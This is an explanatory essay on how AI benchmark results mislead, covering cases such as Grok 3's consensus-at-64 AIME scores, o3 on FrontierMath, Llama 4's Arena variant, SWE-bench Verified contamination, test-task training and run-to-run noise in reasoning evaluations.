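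Microsoft called this a record, but the margin over Ultra was 0.06 points. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert gives a standard deviation of 0.22 points between repeated runs of MMLU, measured on other models. The exercise did establish that better prompting could erase Ultra's advertised lead. However, Microsoft labeled every GPT-4 bar in its chart as the November 2023 version, including the 86.4%, which OpenAI had published in March for the original GPT-4. Some of the rise from 86.4% to 90.10% may therefore come from an updated model.

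Old baselines mattered even more for another result in Google's table, on a set of short programming problems called HumanEval. Google compared Ultra's 74.4% with the 67.0% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4, but Microsoft got 87.8% from GPT-4 with no examples in the prompt. Either GPT-4 had improved since OpenAI's test or the conditions were different, and in both cases 67.0% was a poor guide to what GPT-4 could do that month. Google ran GPT-4 itself on Natural2Code, a new programming test, and Ultra led by one point.

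### Grok 3 and the 64 attempts

In February 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 3, a model that can reason at length before it answers. xAI's announcement, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), reports that the model scored 93.3% on AIME 2025, a high-school mathematics competition whose problems had been public for only a week. A chart in the announcement placed Grok 3 and the smaller Grok 3 mini above o3-mini-high, OpenAI's small reasoning model at its highest effort setting.

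OpenAI employees objected that the top scores for the two Grok models came from "cons@64", short for consensus at 64. The model answers each question 64 times and the most common answer counts. The o3-mini-high score came from single attempts. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* sets out the figures, including the single-attempt scores that xAI had also published:

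| | One attempt | Most common of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3 | 93.3 |
| Grok 3 mini | 82 | 90.8 |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6 | not in xAI's chart |

Grok 3's lead of 6.7 points over o3-mini-high becomes a deficit of 9.3 when each model gets one attempt, and Grok 3 mini's lead of 4.2 becomes a deficit of 4.6. Grok 3, the larger of the two xAI models, scores below Grok 3 mini on a single attempt but above it with voting across repeated samples, which adds 16 points to Grok 3's score.

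*MathArena* (2025), an independent project that tests models on recent competitions, later scored Grok 3 mini at 81.7% on the same exam, almost exactly xAI's single-attempt figure, and o3-mini-high at 86.7%. The exam is short, and the 95% margins are 6.9 and 6.1 points, so these results do not settle which of the two small models was better. They do make it hard to defend a chart that shows both Grok models clearly ahead.

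Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company had followed the example of OpenAI, which had also mixed single-attempt and 64-attempt scores in a chart. Data Phoenix thought the precedent weak, with good reason. OpenAI had handicapped its new model, o3-mini, by comparing its score from one attempt with the older o1's score from 64, so readers could trust the result if o3-mini still won. xAI had given the advantage of 64 attempts to the model it was selling.

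A score from many attempts can also mean something quite different from a consensus. In "pass@k", common in tests of programming, a problem counts as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. The obvious way to measure it is to make k attempts and see whether any succeeds, but the result for each problem is then largely luck. Putting the success rate from a few attempts into the formula 1 − (1 − rate)^k is less noisy but biased, and for k above 1 it comes out too low on average. Lambert credits the standard remedy to the paper on Codex, an early OpenAI programming model. The tester makes n attempts, where n is at least k, counts the c correct ones, and calculates

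pass@k = average over problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)].

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n are all failures. If a model solves a problem in 2 of 10 attempts, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 77.8%. The biased formula would give 67.2% for pass@5. Pass@5 is a fair description of a system that can check its own work, for example by running a program against tests. On an exam without such a check, somebody has to pick out the correct answer, and a majority vote over the ten attempts would choose the wrong one if the eight failures agreed.

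Models given the same number of attempts can still use different amounts of computing. A reasoning model can write a short or a very long chain of thought before its one answer, and the "high" in o3-mini-high is a setting that controls this. On AIME 2025, *MathArena* measured o3-mini at 48.3% on low effort, 76.7% on medium and 86.7% on high. All three are single-attempt scores, and the 38-point difference between the lowest and highest comes from the effort setting. Grok 3 mini went from 65.0% to 81.7% with higher effort. A stricter comparison would fix the number of words each model may generate, or the cost. Lambert observes that comparisons between companies rarely control for this.

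### o3 on FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI compiled. When OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, other models were solving less than 2% of them. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said on a livestream that o3 could get over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", as reported in *Nobody's Perfect*, an article on the technology site Techstrong. Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while answering. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and two days later Epoch AI published its own result for the released model, around 10%.

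*Nobody's Perfect* also quotes Epoch AI's suggested explanations for the difference between the 25% and 10% scores. OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold or more test-time compute, or it may have tested on the 180 problems in the November 2024 edition, while Epoch AI used the 290 in an edition from February 2025. The model had changed too. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* notes that the December score belonged to a prerelease version, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports OpenAI's confirmation that the public o3 was a different model from the o3-preview that ARC Prize had tested in December.

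The change of problems cannot easily explain the whole difference. Even if the larger edition contained all 180 of the earlier problems, and all 29 problems the released model solved (10% of 290) were among them, the model would have scored 16% on the earlier edition. The remaining 9 points or more would have to come from the model, the scaffold, the computing or luck. In ARC Prize's own December results, lifting the limits on computing alone raised o3-preview's score on its grid puzzles from 76% to 88%.

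OpenAI replied that it had adjusted the released model for ordinary use. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, quotes the company's phrase "tuned for speed". OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure that matched what Epoch AI later found, according to GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025), and Chen had mentioned the special settings aloud. The announcement therefore accurately described a system that existed in December, but it was a mistake to expect 25% from the product that went on sale in April. Chen's qualification was easy to lose once the number began to circulate. At 10%, the released model was still well ahead of the 2% that rival models had scored in December, but its lead was about 8 points, not the roughly 23 that the announcement had implied.

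OpenAI had commissioned FrontierMath, but Epoch AI could not disclose this publicly without OpenAI's permission, which it obtained only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the arrangement. OpenAI's involvement made an independent re-run more valuable, although Epoch AI was itself a party to the contract.

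### Llama 4 Maverick and the best of 27 variants

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, write their own prompts, so the test has no fixed questions. Two unnamed models answer each prompt, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents.

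In early April 2025 Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick entered the Arena rankings in second place. Users were puzzled because the version available to them seemed worse than models ranked below it. The likely reason, given in the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that the model on the Arena was a different version, "optimized for conversationality". GizmoTechGuru reports that Meta admitted advertising scores from a different version than the one it gave developers. The setup was the same for everybody and the rating correctly measured the version tested, but that version had different weights and was not available to customers.

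Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had been testing many versions. Their study covers 243 models and about two million votes. They counted 27 unnamed Meta models on the main leaderboard in March 2025 alone, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had ten private models between January and March. A company could test as many models as the site had room for, publish one and drop the rest.

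Choosing the highest-scoring of many variants raises the reported score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each one's rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will exceed the true value by about two standard errors on average, or 20 points. On the Arena's scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of the votes, but several models may be within 20 points of each other.

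Singh and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Cohere, tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also submitted two different candidates for the final version of a larger model. These received ratings of 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

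LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects, correctly, that the difference between the identical copies was statistical noise, since their margins of error overlapped. Singh and colleagues never thought otherwise. A company exploits this noise when it publishes the higher of two ratings.

LMArena's criticism of the paper's simulation is stronger. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 variants in their main text. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note making LMArena's case, argues that such figures depend entirely on how widely the simulated variants are assumed to differ. It adds that part of the simulated gain comes from finding a variant that really is better, which is what a benchmark is for, and that only the part due to chance is a bias. In LMArena's own simulation,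 that part is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and LMArena expects it to shrink toward zero as new visitors vote.

The two sides' estimates of the effect of chance are closer than they appear. The best of 50 equal variants should score about 2.25 standard errors too high, so a bias of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5. Cohere's identical copies had 95% margins of roughly 20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10. The difference comes mainly from the number of votes. LMArena had been announcing ratings after 2,000 votes, counted from the start of private testing. At that point the standard error would be about 6 points by LMArena's reckoning, and the best of 27 equal variants would score about 12 points too high by chance alone. That is enough to move a model past a close rival, but far too little to lift a mediocre one to second place.

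LMArena also denied favoritism. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could use it, and that Cohere had itself tested nine unreleased models in 2025. It had said earlier that its rules prevented companies from reporting only their highest test score, because it published the score of the model they released. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, found that answer disappointing, since a company that can test dozens of models and drop the low scorers without disclosing them still has a strong incentive to do so. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. LMArena agreed to a milder rule. If a company has tested more than ten models in parallel, the site now treats the released model's rating as "provisional" until the model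 receives 2,000 new votes.

Fresh votes remove the luck from a variant's win, but they don't show whether it won by being more capable or by writing in a style that visitors like. They also would not have helped with Maverick, because more votes for the conversational version would only have measured that version more precisely. A check that the model on the leaderboard was the same as the released model would have helped.

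### A fall in score mistaken for a loss of ability

Model changes have also been mistaken for capability losses. In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* Accuracy at identifying whether a given number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many people took this as proof of some users' complaints that GPT-4 was getting worse.

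Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton (Kapoor later co-wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion*), replied within days in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They noticed that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a program could score 100% by always answering "prime" or zero by always answering "not prime", without doing any mathematics in either case. When they tried numbers that were not prime, they found that the March version tended to call numbers prime whether or not they were, and the June version tended to call them not prime. They argued that the model's habit had changed and that the test did not measure its ability separately from that habit.

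They made a similar point about programming. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran directly as code had dropped steeply, but the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which help people reading it in a chat window. The test counted those answers as failures without checking whether the code inside was correct.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection means that the fall from 97.6% to 2.4% isn't evidence of lost ability, but it doesn't rule out a real loss. In a revised version of their paper, Chen, Zaharia and Zou mixed primes with other numbers and still found that accuracy dropped from 84% to 51%, which is about what guessing would give. They attributed part of the drop to the June version being less likely to follow the instruction to think step by step. If so, a different prompt might have recovered the ability, but a user with the old prompt would have had no way of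 knowing that.

### How much prompts matter now

Prompting tricks add much less to test scores than they did when Microsoft replied to Google. A later Microsoft study, *From Medprompt to o1*, found that o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, largely outperformed GPT-4 with Medprompt on medical questions, even without a special prompt. Adding solved examples to the prompt made o1-preview worse. Developers now train models to do much of what elaborate prompts made them do in 2023.

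Scores for gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% across prompts, a difference that was not statistically significant. Epoch AI saw scores vary about as much when it repeated the test with nothing changed. Because the test is so short, a score near 77% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the test could miss a prompt effect of a point or two.

Earlier studies had found far larger effects. In some, merely labeling the answer options with numbers instead of letters reversed the ranking of several models. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that the scoring method was responsible. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 differently worded prompts for each, and scored the results in two ways. The traditional method uses fixed rules. For multiple-choice questions it compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options, and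 for most others it looks for an answer in an expected form. In the second method, another language model read each written answer and decided whether it meant the same as the correct one.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC Prize's puzzles, the accuracy of Google's small model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under the traditional scoring, depending on the prompt. The standard deviation was 28 points, and it fell to half a point with the language model as judge. The average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different prompts also rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Human markers largely agreed with the judge, so these changes were not simply the result of lenient marking. Carefully written fixed rules could also work well. On a mathematics benchmark whose scoring program recognizes equivalent expressions, the two methods gave almost the same stable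 rankings.

For the multiple-choice tests, though, Hua and colleagues changed both how the model answers and how its answers are marked. The traditional method never lets the model write anything, while the judge marks a written answer, so some of the improvement may come from letting the model answer in words. The prompt also still mattered for individual questions. When people marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from GPQA-Diamond, the verdict was the same under all 12 prompts for only 52% of the questions. On the rest, the model was right under some prompts and wrong under others, differences that mostly cancel out in the average. The ranking of the four open models on that benchmark also varied with the prompt, with a correlation of 0.50 between prompts even when the judge did the marking.

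## Test preparation and better data credited as model progress, 2023 to 2026

A comparison between two models can be unfair even with identical prompts, attempts and scoring if only one model has practiced for the test. The practice happens during training, which the tester usually can't see. Training on the test's own questions, called contamination, is plainly a fault, but training on other material of the same kind, called test-task training, is often deliberate. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, compared all 1,535 of its training tasks for AI agents with 3,251 benchmark items to look for copies and close paraphrases. Such a check can find contamination, but it can't show whether an agent that improves has become better at computer work in general or only at the kind of task it practiced.

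### Equal preparation for 56 models

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, estimated how much of the recent progress in open language models came from preparing them for benchmark tasks. They tested 56 base models, which have not yet been turned into chat assistants, with between 70 million and 70 billion weights. They used two benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K, the second of which is a set of multi-step school mathematics problems. They divided the models into those from before November 2023 and those from after. From about then, developers began to mention in their technical reports that they added question-and-answer material to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Some developers had also chosen the mixture of pretraining data that gave the best benchmark scores.

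Models also differ in how much computing went into them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated each model's pretraining compute as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. Then they fitted this equation:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is a model's accuracy and C is its compute. r is the score from guessing, and c is the log of the compute at which models begin to beat guessing. The slope α is the gain from more compute, and ε is noise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same compute.

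The newer models' advantage was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave all 56 models the same extra training and tested them again. The training for MMLU used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks' training sets, and the training for GSM8K used about 600,000 mathematics problems. The advantage shrank to about half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models had improved a great deal, some from the level of guessing, while the newer ones had gained little.

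In a second experiment, the researchers gave the practice material only to older models. These models outscored copies that had not received it by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 points on GSM8K. Both gains were slightly larger than the newer models' original advantage over the older ones.

They also changed the form of the questions. In a "cloze" test the model never sees a list of options, and the tester checks which answer the model considers the likeliest continuation of the question. Two benchmarks normally use this form: ARC-Challenge, the school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote both as multiple-choice tests and turned MMLU into a cloze test. The gap between newer and older models, in points, was:

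| | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

Only the gaps in the middle column are statistically significant. The newer models had mostly become better at multiple-choice questions rather than more knowledgeable. Memorizing MMLU's answers would not explain why they also outperformed older models on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag once the options appeared in a list.

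This result concerns progress per unit of compute, and doesn't imply that larger models only look better, because models with more compute still scored higher after equal preparation. The newer models also kept some of their advantage on some benchmarks. Equal preparation reduced it only from 3.6 points to 2.4 on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that the practice material was a poor match for MMLU Pro, which has ten options per question, because most of the practice questions had four. When they cut MMLU Pro to four options, the advantage fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. They did not run a similar check for MATH, so some of the newer models' advantage there may reflect broader progress.

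### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

The same practice affects a well-known claim about large models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. MMLU scores seemed to fit this definition because they stayed near guessing level in smaller models and then rose quickly in larger ones.

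Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, among older models, MMLU scores began to rise at about 10²² arithmetic operations of pretraining, roughly what it took to train a model with 6.9 billion weights. After the models were trained on 64,000 practice examples, scores began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, the scale of a model with 410 million weights. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute then explained 95% of the variation between models, up from 63%. Much of what had looked like a sudden gain in knowledge with scale was therefore skill at answering in the required form. A model can also learn to answer in different forms at different times within a single training run. The model in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) became competent at completing factual sentences after 70,000 training steps, but at multiple-choice questions about facts only after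 99,000.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) showed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric can also create an apparent jump. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is p⁵. As p rises evenly from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of correct answers goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the average number of wrong digits falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3's arithmetic. Scores that required every digit to be right jumped, while a measure of how far each answer was from the correct one improved smoothly. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

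The choice of metric doesn't explain every sharp rise in scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still found a sharp rise in MMLU scores after replacing accuracy with the Brier score, which gives partial credit according to the probability the model assigns to the right option. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, also concludes that some jumps remain under continuous metrics.

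### OpenAI stops using SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had curated in 2024. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 problems from a 500-problem coding benchmark, all of which its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. In 35.5% of those reviewed, the hidden tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The faulty problems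 make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a perfect programmer who couldn't guess the hidden requirements might score only about 84%.

OpenAI also found evidence of contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that the software's developers had added that parameter in a later version. OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models from different companies about every problem, for up to 15 turns, to check for memorized details. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its ID number.

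The bad tests lowered scores by rejecting correct work, while contamination raised them by helping models pass. The two faults also interacted, because having seen the original fix helps a model most on problems whose tests require something the description omits. As scores approached the ceiling, more of the remaining points depended on such problems.

OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real software work, which is more than the evidence shows. The 31 problems account for 6.2 points, about as much as the whole six-month rise, but OpenAI did not estimate how many of them GPT-5.2 would have failed without memorization, or how many of them earlier models had also solved. The questioning proved that the models had seen some of the problems, but it did not measure how much this had raised their scores. Still, a benchmark with so little room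 for higher scores and an unknown amount of memorization is a poor way to compare new models, and OpenAI was using progress in software work to track risk under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination and no model that could recite a complete fix.

### Duplicates in other words

The usual defense against contamination is to delete training documents that share long strings of text with a test question. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for "semantic duplicates", which this method can miss because they state the same problem in other words. Learning to solve a duplicate is enough to solve the test question. The researchers searched a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all the data from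 later training stages of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish its training data. They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems they took from CodeForces, a programming contest site. No single standard filter would have removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs.

Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the problems in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, accuracy on the half with no duplicates in the training data rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, as much as on the other half. Accuracy on a related test of detective puzzles did not change. They call this shallow generalization, because the model improves on unseen questions from the same benchmark but not on a different benchmark of the same skill.

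The evidence that the gain stopped there is weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the detective puzzles, where guessing would give 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. On MBPP, the gain extended further. Training on reworded duplicates raised accuracy by 7.2 points on the unpracticed half and by 11.7 points on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark.

Spiesberger and colleagues also trained models with four duplicates of each practiced problem per 10,000 training examples, a more realistic rate that they had estimated for MBPP. Three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unpracticed MuSR problems than copies trained without the duplicates. But because the researchers duplicated 125 problems at once, one training example in 20 was a duplicate of a MuSR problem, which may be a far higher share than is usual for a benchmark of that size. They describe benchmark gains as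 confounded rather than illusory.

### "Algorithmic progress" and what it includes

A similar dispute concerns credit for progress in training. Researchers commonly divide that progress into more computing power and "algorithmic progress". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines algorithmic progress as needing less training compute for the same capability, through better algorithms or better data, and says the name is something of a misnomer. Researchers don't observe it directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that they usually assume capability equals A times training compute and solve for A. Economists estimate technological progress in the same way, as the growth left over after counting capital and labor. A therefore includes the effects of everything that wasn't measured separately, including better data.

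Ho and colleagues estimated that language models needed 22,000 times less compute in 2023 than in 2012 for the same performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* describes experiments that looked for that factor. The researchers removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. Most components reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate reductions gave a factor of 21.7, but the combined improvements reduced compute by a factor of only 7.9 compared with an LSTM, an older kind of network, because the improvements overlapped.

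Next they trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating to 2023 computing budgets, they estimated that the switch to the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and amount of data reduced it by a factor of 3.7, and everything else by a factor of 2.6. Together these account for a factor of about 3,360 out of the 22,000, leaving a factor of 6.5 unexplained. The 22,000 may be too high, since a critic cited in the study argues that correcting for bias could reduce it about tenfold.

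The total is a long extrapolation from scaling experiments whose largest model had 29 million weights, and it is sensitive to small errors in the measured trend. The researchers based their LSTM on the practice of Melis and colleagues, but acknowledge that LSTMs might scale better than they measured if tuned thoroughly at every size. They also ran no experiments on datasets. They judged models by how well each predicted a given collection of text, which makes it hard to compare models trained on different collections, so their results are little help in estimating how much better data contributed.

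AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data accounts for the largest part of what people call algorithmic progress. Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has almost the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Millidge credits its training data, which is larger and much closer to the tasks that benchmarks measure, and compares the change to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores over the generations. In Millidge's account, developers have moved from raw web pages to material written to teach the tested skills. Millidge admitted to offering no detailed evidence and proposed an experiment that would train old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same compute.

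In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined each of seven published model recipes, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025, with each of seven public datasets from the same years. For each combination, they measured how much compute it took to reach a given average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At their largest budget, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

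Patel and Han conclude that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. Their own figures suggest a considerable overlap. Independent savings of 12.0 and 3.7 would multiply to about 44. But the saving they measured when changing both together was 1.57 times a year, which over six years comes to only 15. A simple additive formula can fit most of a table of scores and still be wrong about the corner where everything is new. (They ran most combinations only once, so noise could account for some of the difference.)

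The experiment was also small, with a maximum of 10¹⁹ operations, and the authors expect careful data selection to matter less for large models. They add that better recipes may have been valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which a small experiment can't show. The experiment didn't cover synthetic data or reinforcement learning, which they consider responsible for much of the progress since 2024.

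The two experiments are more consistent than their titles suggest. The first attributes most of the gain since 2012 to the transformer, which by 2019 was already the baseline in the second. Both found that later design changes saved only a small factor.

A higher benchmark score from better data doesn't show how general the gain is. One of the newer datasets was built with a filter that predicts which documents will improve a model's performance. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, which scores documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and keeps the top 10%. Training on data chosen this way is partly training for the test. In Patel and Han's tests, models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than models trained on web pages that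 Reddit users had linked to. They think this may be because their tests covered little of what the Pile teaches. The order might have been different on a test of coding or law.

### Why preparation is not cheating

A fair reply is that training a model simply means preparing it on relevant data. A model that has practiced mathematics problems can solve more of them, and a user with such problems benefits whether the improvement came from a clever design or from better exercises. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues accept this. They compare test-task training to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which lies at 2,340 meters. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, and the organizers responded by letting everyone train that way. In the paper's own figures, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights closely matched Llama 2 with 70 billion after a similar amount of pretraining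 compute, and the smaller model is much cheaper to run.

Spiesberger and colleagues consider a stronger version of the argument, that developers could cover every common task in training and stop worrying about how models handle unfamiliar ones. They call this position valid, but want developers who hold it to acknowledge that their benchmarks no longer test what they were built to test. Millidge concludes that if experts have to write examples for each skill, the models still lack the general learning ability that a human-level system would need.

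It is fair to credit a model with what it can do after extra training. The relabeling starts when someone treats a gain on the tasks it was trained on as evidence of its ability on other tasks, or as evidence that the company has a better method, when a competitor could match the gain with a few days of extra training on the right questions.

### Telling a general gain from a narrow one

Questions written after a model's training ended can be used to detect memorized answers, but not practice at that type of question. GPQA, a restricted-access benchmark, and MuSR, which was then new, were supposed to be free of contamination. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still found that newer models scored about 1.5 points higher on both than older models trained with equal compute. The lead disappeared when all the models received the same preparation.

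Testing the same knowledge in another form, as with the cloze version of MMLU, can separate knowledge from exam technique. A related benchmark that the developer hasn't practiced for also shows whether the skill carries over. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting one beside every main result, chosen so that the model scores well above chance. A gain on the main test alone is probably narrow, while a gain on both, such as Olmo 3's on MBPP and HumanEval, is at least somewhat general, provided that the developer hadn't practiced for the second test too.

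Equal preparation is a matched re-test in which the models also get equal training. It shows what the older model could have done with the same practice. It can require a lot of computing time, and preparing the 56 models took about 10,000 hours on high-end processors. It also needs a suitable set of practice problems, though *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version that uses reinforcement learning and needs no such set. That version brought models' rankings on two mathematics benchmarks much closer together. Both versions require access to a model's weights, or at least a way to train it further. Outsiders have neither for most commercial models, so they are left with fresh questions and related tests.

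## Reasoning gains that shrank when re-tested, 2025 to 2026

Open models are easier to check because anyone can download the weights and run them again. In 2025 several groups re-tested models from a wave of papers on mathematical reasoning. These papers followed OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025), which showed that reinforcement learning could teach a large model to work through hard problems at length before answering. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, also described how it had trained R1. Universities and small companies then tried similar training on open models small enough for them to afford to train, often with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, and many soon reported large gains.

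In the usual training method, the model answers a mathematics problem several times, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it isn't. An algorithm called GRPO then makes the model more likely to produce answers that scored above the average for that problem. The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate written solutions, often from a stronger model. Developers typically reported results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on AIME, which has only 30 questions.

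### How far chance can move an AIME score

On a 30-question exam, one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. For a model that gets 40% right, the standard error of a single run is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 30) = 0.089,

or about 9 points. This formula treats the questions as a random draw from a large supply, so it includes the luck of which ones are on the exam. Repeated runs on the same exam vary less, because a model gets some questions right nearly every time and others almost never.

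*Evaluation is All You Need* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists the results of repeated runs of R1-Distill 1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions. In 62 runs on AIME 2024 with identical settings, the model averaged 31.2%, but single runs scored anywhere from 20.0% to 43.3%. The standard deviation was 6.0 points, less than the 8.5 that the binomial formula predicts, but two runs of the unchanged model could still differ by 15 points. A developer who published only the best run would report a gain of 12 points over the average without any further training.

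Averaging ten runs reduces the standard error to 1.9 points, so a gap of more than about 5 points between two such averages is unlikely to be due to chance. But the runs have to be independent. Zhu and colleagues ran the same model up to 16 times with a fixed random seed, and in 37 of 48 tests the score never changed after the first run, so averaging 16 such runs gives hardly more information than a single run.

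They also varied parts of the setup that papers rarely mention. Scores moved by up to 3.9 points between public versions of the AIME questions that describe the diagrams differently. On GPQA-Diamond, the science test, some testing programs always list the correct answer first. Models scored highest with that order, and changing it usually moved scores by more than 5 points. The experiments show that a favorable setup can produce such gains, but not that anyone chose one for that purpose, although the paper's subtitle includes the phrase "strategic overclaiming". The re-tests came within 2.3 points of DeepSeek's own AIME 2024 scores for four R1-Distill models.

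### Testing every model the same way

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that developers had tested these models in very different ways. Temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, some developers ran AIME once while others averaged scores over 64 runs, and together they used at least seven testing programs.

Changing only the temperature moved a model's score by up to 15 points. The AIME 2024 score of one 1.5-billion-parameter model varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters with different hardware, even after averaging over several seeds. Hardware may not explain the full 8 points, because the highest and lowest of five ten-run averages would typically differ by about 4 points by chance.

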